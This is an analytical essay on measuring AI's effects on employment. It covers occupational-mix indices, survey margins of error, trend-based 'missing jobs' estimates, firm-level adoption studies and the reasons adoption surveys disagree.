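The Lab judges whether a value is large by comparing the change since ChatGPT's release with the change over similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The employment figures come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that also produces the unemployment rate.

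In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Lab's researchers describe their October 2025 finding that the mix of occupations changed only marginally faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the earlier periods. Cryptopolitan's *Yale researchers play down effects of AI-related job losses* (2025) puts the difference at about one percentage point. The faster change began before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not be its main cause. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady, and exposure did not rise among the unemployed.

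In a workforce of about 160 million, roughly the size of America's, one percentage point is still 1.6 million people. Part of the difference could also be due to chance. Two random samples from an unchanged workforce almost never match exactly, and because the index counts every difference as positive, these errors add up instead of cancelling out. With 50,000 workers in each sample and 20 occupations of equal size, chance alone would produce an index of about 1.1 percent. Averaging several months reduces this error, and comparing periods removes much of it because chance raises the index in all of them. But chance would raise the recent figures more if fewer people now answer the survey.

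The similarity to computers doesn't rule out large effects later. The Lab's researchers point out that computers and the internet took decades to have their full effect on work, so 33 months of data may not distinguish a technology that will eventually transform offices from one that never will. They compare their method to a detector that could miss a small stove fire but not a burning house. The results are good evidence against sudden mass displacement, and the researchers don't claim much more.

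Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from the same week's news, attributing weak hiring more to economic conditions and government actions than to automation. The index can't support that conclusion because it doesn't distinguish between causes.

The Lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations still did not clearly follow AI's arrival. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 result because firms had another year to reorganize. But according to the consultancy McKinsey, the Lab considers a growing gap between younger and older graduates consistent with AI affecting people at the start of their careers. McKinsey adds that economists at the Federal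 Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work.

### What unemployment figures leave out

In August 2025, the Economic Innovation Group compared unemployment among workers with different levels of AI exposure. EIG (2025) found that unemployment was rising among the most exposed fifth of workers, but faster among the least exposed fifth. But the most exposed workers are also better paid and more likely to have degrees, while 70 percent of the least exposed are men. A slump in construction could therefore raise unemployment among the least exposed and hide an effect of AI on the most exposed.

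Unemployment figures are also a poor measure of reduced hiring. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that it is surprisingly hard to determine who is unemployed. The official definition excludes people who have stopped looking for work, such as a graduate who goes back to college after months of rejections. Statisticians also assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so people who have never had a job aren't assigned to any occupation. If AI mainly reduces hiring of beginners, as the payroll records suggest, many of the people affected will be missing from figures on unemployment by occupation.

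### How a large loss disappears in a total

A 20 percent fall in a group that makes up 1 percent of the workforce lowers total employment by only 0.2 percent:

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002.

In a workforce of 160 million, that is 320,000 jobs. If all those workers found jobs in other occupations, total employment would not fall, and the dissimilarity index would rise by 0.2 percentage points. This rise is a fifth of the difference the Lab found between the ChatGPT period and earlier ones.

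The payroll records show the same dilution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the 11 percent fall in exposed jobs reduced total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 by about 6 percentage points. Because fewer than one in ten workers in the sample are that age, the fall lowered employment in the whole sample by at most about 0.6 percent, while total employment in the sample grew by ten times as much over the same period.

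The index could completely miss a shift away from young workers because it doesn't account for age. If an accounting firm hires a 40-year-old instead of a 23-year-old, the number of accountants is the same either way.

New graduates are an even smaller group. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the college majors most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. If 400,000 people a year graduated with these majors, a fall of 5 points would mean 20,000 fewer people in work. That is about 0.01 percent of the workforce, far too few to noticeably affect a national total.

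A count of jobs would also miss the fall in earnings among graduates who did find work. In the payroll records, starting pay had no clear link to AI exposure. Both findings can be true, because each job can pay the same as before while more graduates end up in lower-paying ones.

Errors in measuring exposure shrink the measured effect further. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that the many measures of AI exposure and AI use don't entirely agree. The Budget Lab found little correlation between occupations' exposure scores and how much people used Claude for their tasks. Suppose AI reduces employment by 20 percent in half of all jobs and has no effect on the rest. If a measure puts a quarter of each half in the wrong group, employment will appear to fall by 15 percent in exposed jobs and 5 percent in the others, a gap of 10 points instead of the true 20.

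The commentator Friedman argues that AI has already changed work and that tools like the Lab's index can't detect it. He is right that such tools miss changes within an occupation, as the census did when reporters took over typesetters' keyboard work. But official statistics can also miss jobs that new technologies create, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*. These gaps could therefore hide new work as well as losses, and they aren't evidence of either.

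### How large a fall a survey can show

The Current Population Survey samples about 60,000 households a month, and many don't respond. The standard error of a count (the typical size of its random error) is roughly the square root of the count. If the survey reaches 36 software developers aged 22 to 25, a typical number for one month, the standard error is 6, and the 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 12 developers in either direction.

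Measuring a fall in employment requires two counts, and both contain errors. The table gives the results for young developers and for a much larger group, all workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs. It assumes that the survey reaches 50,000 workers and that 3 percent of them, or 1,500, belong to the larger group.

| | Developers aged 22–25 | All workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 36 | 1,500 |
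| Margin of error for one month | ±33% | ±5% |
| Smallest statistically significant fall between two months | 42% | 7% |
| Fall with a four-in-five chance of being significant | 56% | 10% |

The true thresholds are higher because the calculation treats the survey as a simple random sample of workers. People in the same household or neighborhood often resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. Combining several months makes the estimates more precise, but by less than independent samples would, because the survey interviews the same households repeatedly.

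More than half of young developers could therefore lose their jobs before the survey had a good chance of showing it from one month to another. The survey could probably detect a fall of just over 10 percent among all young workers in exposed jobs. Comparing them with young workers in less exposed jobs adds error. If the sample includes 2,000 of those, the shortfall in exposed jobs would have to reach about 14 percent for the survey to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The survey would probably detect a national shortfall as large as the 19 percent in ADP's records, but probably not one of 5 percent.

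The annual American Community Survey is much larger, but its estimate of a 2.2-point shortfall for young workers in exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024 is still imprecise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage. The result is consistent with no effect, but also with the loss of one in twenty of these jobs.

The interval rules out a national gap as large as the 13.2 points in ADP's records over the same period. If young workers everywhere had fared as they did at ADP's clients, the annual survey would almost certainly have shown it. But the comparison ends in 2024, when the decline within ADP's firms first became statistically significant, so it can't rule out a larger national effect since then.

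### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, compares white-collar employment with its growth before the pandemic. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). RAISE US helps workers train and change jobs as AI spreads. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb lead it, and two dozen companies and philanthropies back it (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026).

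White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below its trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 or so are jobs that the trend predicted but employers never added. The report's researchers stress that employers are failing to hire white-collar workers, not laying them off.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without AI. Nearly seven years have passed since the end of 2019, so a small change in the assumed growth rate has a large effect. Lowering assumed annual growth after 2019 by 0.1 percentage points removes about 230,000 of the missing jobs, and lowering it by 0.7 points removes all of them. White-collar employment growth could have slowed that much for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirements or lower immigration.

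The table compares several baselines. The last row assumes that the country had about 156 million payroll jobs in April 2023. On that assumption, the 4.4 million jobs the rest of the economy has added since then amount to growth of about 3.6 percent.

| Baseline for white-collar jobs | Expected jobs | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Same path, with growth 0.3 points a year lower after 2019 | 32.7 million | 0.8 million |
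| Same path, with growth 0.7 points a year lower after 2019 | 31.9 million | none |
| April 2023 level, with no growth | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| April 2023 level, growing as fast as the rest of the economy | 33.8 million | 1.9 million |

The last baseline gives the largest loss, but it isn't necessarily the best. If hospitals and care homes added many of the other jobs because the population is aging, there is no reason to expect banks and law firms to have grown as fast.

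The estimated shortfall in jobs also depends on which years are used to calculate the trend. The period from 2005 to 2019 includes a deep recession and a long recovery. Suppose accurate counts show that an industry had 100 jobs in 2005, 96 in 2010, 114 in 2019 and 116 in 2026. It added an average of one job a year from 2005 to 2019, but two a year from 2010 to 2019. Extending the first trend to 2026 gives 121 jobs and extending the second gives 128, so the shortfall is either 5 jobs or 12.

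Extending a past trend can also make a technology look better for employment than it is. This would happen with warehouse robots, because online shopping drove so much warehouse hiring after 2012.

The missing jobs and the Budget Lab's results are less contradictory than they appear. On the same assumption about total payroll jobs, the white-collar share fell from about 21 percent in April 2023 to 20 percent in late 2026. An index that divided workers only into white-collar and other jobs would have risen by about one percentage point. The Lab would find that rise unremarkable compared with the changes that followed earlier technologies. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US find a large shortfall because they compare the same labor market with a rising trend. Neither comparison shows how many white-collar jobs there would have been without AI.

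The report's researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, and that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The dates support their caution, since April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for most employers to have reorganized their work around it. If companies had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, white-collar employment would have been unusually high that spring, and some of the later decline would have happened without AI.

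## Comparing employers and workers who use AI with those who do not

Researchers can estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI by comparing employers or workers who use AI with similar ones who don't, since both groups face the same interest rates and economy. This comparison also ties the results to adoption, whereas the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorts people by occupation, so an accountant counts as exposed even if her firm has never used AI.

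Four large studies take this approach or a close variant. Their results range from no measurable effect on pay or hours to a 9 percent fall in junior employment.

### How the comparison works and what can bias it

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. If A is employment at firms that adopt AI and N is employment at similar firms that don't, the estimated effect is

(change in A) − (change in N),

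usually in percent. Suppose the number of junior staff grows by 2 percent at adopters and by 5 percent at non-adopters. The estimated effect is −3 percentage points, even though adopters employ more juniors than before. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, but not anything that affects them differently.

Adopters often differ from other firms before they adopt. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on ChatGPT Enterprise records through March 2026, found that American listed companies that bought the service tended to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more on research. Such companies might have grown faster even without AI, which would make AI appear to increase employment. A software company that hired too many people in 2021 might adopt AI early and also cut jobs for unrelated reasons, which would make AI appear to reduce employment.

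Researchers look for pre-trends to detect this problem. Some also use an instrument, a factor that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but does not otherwise affect its hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues used firms' historical links with universities as the instrument. A firm that has long recruited at a university strong in AI should find specialists more easily, regardless of how its sales are doing. The researchers found that AI reduced demand for workers in exposed occupations, but that growth at adopting firms offset most of the loss.

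Firms may also change their hiring before they use AI much. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three. An employer who expects to need fewer trainees in 2028 may stop recruiting them now. If non-adopters do this as well, comparing them with adopters will not show the effect.

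A firm that adopts AI can also affect employment at its rivals. Suppose two law firms each employ 100 people, and one uses AI to lower its fees and win clients from the other. It grows to 105 employees while its rival shrinks to 95. The comparison shows a gain of 10 percentage points for the adopter, although the two firms together still employ 200 people. And if AI reduced employment by 5 percent at every firm, whether or not the firm used it, the comparison would show no effect. Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because the method measures the difference between the two groups but not the change they share.

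### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

The most detailed records of who uses AI come from Denmark, where the national statistics office can send surveys to people's official digital mailboxes and link the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The employment records run through December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

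Workers who used chatbots fared about the same as similar workers who didn't. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. There was also no effect among daily users, and no significant effect in any single occupation.

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't. They found no difference in total employment, in hiring and departures, or in the employment of people early in their careers. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the American payroll records, but employers who had adopted chatbots did not account for the fall. This counts against the view that employers are using AI to replace beginners, though it would count less if employers without AI had also stopped hiring beginners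 in anticipation of it.

Chatbots changed how people worked. About 17 percent of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8 percent of other users. Among all users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. This fits the delay between adopting a machine and reorganizing staff around it. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Too few users changed occupation to raise average earnings, and people who move to better-paid occupations may differ from those who stay.

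The main weakness of the workplace comparison is that many workers used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them. About 40 percent of workers at those workplaces had used one at work, compared with nearly 80 percent where employers took an active role. If AI's effect were proportional to the share of workers who use it, the difference between the two groups would be only about two-fifths of the effect of going from no use to universal use. If the measured difference were at most 2 percent, the full effect could therefore be as large as 5 percent.

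Much of the use was also light. Even at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, offered training and provided a company chatbot, only 28 percent of workers used one daily.

### Fewer juniors or more seniors

Researchers who infer adoption from job advertisements have found larger changes. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, combined advertisements with the LinkedIn résumés of 65 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms (3.7 percent) had done so, and these firms had about 16 percent of the jobs.

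Between 2015 and 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and non-adopters. It began to fall behind at adopters in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. The main cause was slower hiring, since departures also fell. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to, which suggests that these firms were already expanding.

Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which largely removes the effect of shocks to the whole firm, and again found a decline of roughly 9 percent. They found no sign that juniors at adopting firms were more sensitive to interest rates. But other changes that mainly affect juniors at technologically advanced firms, such as remote work, could still explain part of the result.

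The decline also began suspiciously soon after ChatGPT's release. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger repeated the analysis, counting time from each firm's first advertisement. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. There was no significant difference in the two years before it. This is better evidence that AI was responsible, but the data end in 2025, so only firms that adopted by 2023 have eight quarters of later records, and early adopters may not be typical.

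The researchers suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work soon. They can't test this directly, and they note that the decline may be temporary if those expectations were too high.

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) dealt with the differences between adopters and other firms by studying multinationals. A subsidiary in Brazil may start using AI because its parent company has adopted it, whether or not business in Brazil is growing. They compared foreign subsidiaries of adopting companies with similar subsidiaries of other companies, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries.

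Junior workers' share of employment fell by 1.9 percentage points at companies that adopted AI, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). The number of senior employees rose by 6.7 percent over five years and the number of juniors fell by 3 percent.

Most of the fall in the junior share came from hiring more senior staff. With the reported changes, a subsidiary that had 30 juniors and 70 seniors would end up with about 29 juniors and 75 seniors, and its junior share would fall from 30 to 28 percent. If the number of juniors had stayed at 30, the share would still have fallen to 28.7 percent, about two-thirds of the full drop. A falling junior share is therefore weak evidence of displacement unless the number of juniors falls too.

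Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe their evidence of overall employment growth as only suggestive, although the article's headline is that AI adoption drives hiring. Their main results come from subsidiaries of multinationals, which may have more money and expertise for adopting AI than local firms.

### Estimating exposure to AI agents from share prices

An AI agent carries out a series of steps, such as searching a database, running code and editing a file, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied agents specifically in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. Few companies publish how much they use agents, so the researchers estimated each company's exposure from its share price.

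They measured total use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Borri and colleagues classed tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a request to use another program. For each listed company, they then estimated

stock return = α + β × growth in agentic tokens + γ × market return + error

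over 26 weeks. A company has a high β if its shares tend to do better than the market would predict in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly. The researchers treat β as investors' collective judgment of how much agents will affect the company.

They compared these scores with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 companies. A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower growth over nine months. For a company with the average 334 postings a month, the six-month figure is about seven fewer postings a month. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict postings once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents.

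Share prices and hiring plans can both respond to a company's prospects, so Borri and colleagues also studied a single event. On September 29, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent that could work for longer without supervision. Exposure measured just before the release was not significantly related to job postings in earlier months. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure predicted 4.73 percent lower growth in postings over the six months after the release.

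The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. After accounting for general AI exposure, the estimated decline was 4.5 percent for non-senior jobs and a statistically insignificant 0.4 percent for senior ones. Postings that expected applicants to use AI tools also hardly declined. Advertised pay did not fall.

After nine months, average postings had risen by about 7 percent at the quarter of companies with the least exposure and fallen by about 1 percent at the quarter with the most, so nearly all of the gap came from growth at the less exposed companies.

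The biggest weakness is that a company's β may be a poor measure of its use of agents. A β one standard deviation higher raised the chance that a company would mention AI agents in its official reports over the next six months by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 5.5 percent. Even at two standard deviations above average, the chance would be only about 8 percent. Each β is also estimated from at most 26 weekly returns. Other news in those weeks, such as a change in tariffs, could move some companies' shares while agent use happened to be growing.

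The estimated effect was close to zero in high technology and largest in health care. This is also puzzling, because coding made up a third of the tokens in a sample of OpenRouter requests from 2026, so software companies should be among the first to need fewer people. Technology companies may be hiring people to build and sell agents, which would hide job losses elsewhere in the same companies, but the study doesn't test this.

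The timing also raises doubts. In October and November 2025, the first two months after the release, the estimated fall in posting growth was already 3.8 percent, about four-fifths of the six-month figure. Yet agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens had risen only from 8.5 percent in September to 11.8 percent in November, before reaching 50 percent in March 2026. Employers may have cut back before they used agents much, or something else may have affected the same companies that autumn.

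Exposure to agents also explains less than 1 percent of the variation in posting growth between companies. This makes exposure a poor predictor of what any one company will do, but it does not refute the finding, because a real effect can be small compared with everything else that influences hiring. The sample covers only listed companies, which account for about 18 percent of American postings, and OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's tokens. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring.

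### Why the results differ

The table's last column gives agents' share of OpenRouter tokens in the final month of each study's data, as a rough guide to the kind of AI in use then.

| Study | Where | Data through | Evidence of adoption or exposure | Main result | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | December 2024 | survey answers | no effect above 2% on pay or hours | none recorded |
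| Hosseini and Lichtinger | United States | March 2025 | advertisement for an AI integrator | junior employment 9% lower | 3.5% |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | 41 countries | March 2026 | advertisements involving generative AI | junior share 1.9 points lower | 50.6% |
| Borri and colleagues | United States | July 2026 | share prices | posting growth 2.11% lower per standard deviation | 67.3% |

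Differences between countries probably explain little of the disagreement. Danes have taken up generative AI about as readily as Americans. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found that losses among junior workers were somewhat larger in richer and more digitized economies, so an effect should appear early in Denmark.

Job protection is an unlikely explanation because Danish employers, like American ones, can hire and dismiss people at low cost, which is also why Denmark is useful to researchers. Both American studies also point to weaker hiring, which rules against dismissal do little to prevent.

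The choice of outcome matters more. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 200 people a year through advertisements, then posts 4.73 percent fewer advertisements. If each one leads to one hire, the company hires about nine fewer people, which reduces its staff by less than 1 percent in the first year. A study that can only rule out effects above 2 percent might miss that. But the Danish researchers also looked at hiring and early-career jobs separately, so a broad measure can't fully explain their null result.

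The studies also use different standards for adoption. A Danish employer could count as an adopter if it encouraged staff to use chatbots, as most employers in the 11 occupations did in some form, while an American firm had to advertise for someone to build AI into its work. Advertising for such a person is probably a larger commitment and more typical of large firms that differ from the rest in other ways. Stronger adoption and these other differences between firms would both produce a larger estimate.

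We can learn little about 2026 from the Danish findings, mainly because they cover chatbots rather than agents. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the first agentic tokens in OpenRouter's data date from January 18, 2025. A user who drafts a letter with a chatbot still has to send it, file it and deal with the reply, while an agent may be able to do all of these. Agents could therefore reduce recruitment in 2026 even if chatbots had no measurable effect on employment in 2024.

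This explanation doesn't account for the difference between the Danish results and those of Hosseini and Lichtinger, because both studies cover 2023 and 2024, when the technology was mostly chatbots. Anticipation, the stricter definition of adoption and differences between adopters and other firms are more plausible explanations. The data don't show how much each contributed.

### AI that changes during the study

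The switches that telephone companies installed did much the same job in 1920 as in 1930, so Feigenbaum and Gross could pool data from cities that converted years apart. Researchers who study AI can't assume that adopters in different years got the same technology.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple during a six-month study of job postings and grow almost sixfold in nine months.

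The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

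A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three working days. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check, and the model fails half of the tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic tests. An employer who has to check all of the model's work may save little labor.

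Rapid improvement can still make an accurate average misleading. Suppose chatbots reduce junior hiring by 1 percent and agents reduce it by 6 percent. A two-year study that covers 18 months of chatbots and six months of agents would find an average fall of 2.25 percent:

(18 × 1 + 6 × 6) / 24 = 2.25.

That figure overstates the effect of chatbots and is less than half the effect of agents. A forecaster who used it for the following year would underestimate the loss, even if agents did not improve further.

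Borri and colleagues measured exposure to agents separately from exposure to AI in general, which helps with this problem but doesn't account for delay. If a firm bought chatbots in 2023, spent two years reorganizing and cut its hiring in late 2025, researchers comparing firms before and after the release of a new agent could wrongly attribute the cut to the agent. To separate the effects of the two technologies, they would need to know which tools each firm used, when it began to use them and when it changed its staffing plans. They can learn little of this from share prices and advertisements for AI specialists.

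## Which early indicators of AI's effects are reliable

Researchers have no full record of which employers use AI, what they use it for and when they began, so they rely on partial indicators such as surveys, card payments and job advertisements. It helps to know what each one counts, who is missing from it, whether its definition has changed, and whether it has predicted employment. Nobody has yet shown that any indicator below predicts AI's effect on employment, mainly because the indicators are only a few years old.

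### The Census Bureau's business survey

The most widely quoted adoption figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends it to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks. Since September 2023, the bureau has asked whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months.

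The Census Bureau originally asked companies whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". A company that used AI only for marketing or bookkeeping could truthfully answer no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* noted that a software company might not know how to answer. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions".

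In EIG's comparison of the two surveys, reported AI use rose from about 10 percent of businesses in September to 17.3 percent in November, after the survey question changed. Adoption had grown by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, so nearly all of the increase came from the new question.

No single correction can make the old figures comparable with the new ones, because the jump differed so much between industries. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) found that the reported adoption rate rose by 47 percent in professional services, to about 33 percent of firms, and by 159 percent in manufacturing, to about 12 percent.

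Even the new wording may miss much of firms' AI use. Europe's main survey lists eight kinds of AI and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) used European answers and American figures for early 2025 to predict that 34 percent of American firms would report using AI if asked a broader question, twice the share the Census Bureau then found. Firms may recognize more of their own AI use when a survey lists the technologies.

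The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called artificial intelligence (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference to the results. The last reading under the old name was 24.6 percent, and the next two were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied.

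Small changes in the survey's results have also misled people. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show large companies giving up AI, with adoption falling from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. Only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 businesses that answer each survey have at least 250 employees, so the margin of error for one reading was about 3 points, and averaging six readings would still have left a margin of more than 1 point. By October 2026, under the survey's broader wording, adoption among companies of that size was 40.7 percent.

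About 90 percent of the businesses that receive the survey don't answer it, and about a tenth of those that answer say they don't know whether they use AI. The survey also leaves out farms and businesses without employees. The economist John Haltiwanger reports in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that there has been a dramatic increase in new businesses that are unlikely to hire anyone. He suspects that their owners use AI for work that support staff would have done. If he is right, the survey misses some of the firms where AI most completely replaces hiring.

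Businesses have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was close to that. In the winter of 2025–26, they expected the rate to reach 22 percent within six months, and readings in June and July 2026 were between 20.6 and 21.8 percent. The accuracy of these forecasts doesn't show how AI affects jobs.

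### Why estimates for the same month differ

At the end of 2025, published estimates of AI adoption in the United States ranged from 18 to 78 percent.

| Survey | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | December 2025 | firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census supplement | November 2025 – January 2026 | workers at firms that use AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
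| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | workers at firms that use language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | workers at firms that use AI | 78% |

Individuals answer the Real-Time Population Survey, while executives answer the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty. The 32 percent figure comes from questions the Census Bureau added to its survey that winter. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed the responses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

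A firm-weighted adoption rate counts every firm equally, while a worker-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of workers. The two rates differ greatly because most American firms are tiny, but most Americans work for big ones. The table below combines Allen's figures on firm size with the Census adoption rates that Willison charted for October 2026. The rate for the smallest group is a simple average of the rates for its four size classes.

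| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the adoption rates by the share of firms gives

0.950 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23 percent.

Weighting the same rates by the share of workers gives

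0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34 percent.

The same firms' answers therefore support a headline that fewer than a quarter of American businesses use AI, or one that more than a third of Americans work for a business that does. Neither figure measures the share of workers who use AI. If one department of a hospital with 5,000 employees uses AI to read scans, the second figure includes all 5,000.

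Weighting by employment explains less of the gap between the Census figure (18 percent) and the Atlanta figure (78 percent) than economists sometimes suggest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting raised the Census figure only to 32 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. Allen thinks that weighting and the choice of firms together explain much of the gap.

Haltiwanger, who worked on the Census study, says its rates reach 50 to 70 percent among larger firms in industries such as finance and information, and that this matches the Federal Reserve's surveys. If so, those surveys probably over-represent such firms, since the Census rate for workers in all industries is only 32 percent. About 1,000 American firms took part in the Atlanta survey. Allen adds that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI, to show that they are making their companies more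 efficient.

### What workers report

Surveys of workers can measure how much people use AI as well as whether they use it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of employed adults in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that only 6.3 percent of all working hours were spent using it. If users worked average hours, they spent about 14 percent of them using AI on average, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. Most of them probably don't use it every day, since six months earlier 41 percent of workers had used it at all and 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week.

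Other surveys give lower numbers. A study by Gallup and two nonprofits found that 28 percent of American employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). In November 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey had already found that 35 percent had used generative AI in the previous week. Gallup's figure covers every kind of AI, so it should be higher if the samples and dates were comparable.

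Workers' and employers' answers are also hard to reconcile. In the Census supplement, firms employing 41 percent of all workers said their staff used AI for some tasks. Not everyone at those firms uses AI, so the employers' answers imply that well under 41 percent of workers do, yet the worker survey found that 41 percent used it themselves. Managers may not know what their staff do with chatbots, or keen users may be more willing to answer a survey about AI. The worker survey also includes public employees and self-employed people, whom the Census survey omits.

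The share of working hours spent using AI is more useful for studying employment than the share of people who use it. A clerk who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who uses an agent all day both count as users, but only the programmer's use is likely to change how many workers an employer needs.

### Card payments

Payment records don't depend on what respondents remember or choose to admit. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, counts a customer as an adopter in a given month if the customer paid for an AI product that month. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of its more than 85,000 customers did. The Census survey covering the end of that month found an adoption rate of 24.6 percent.

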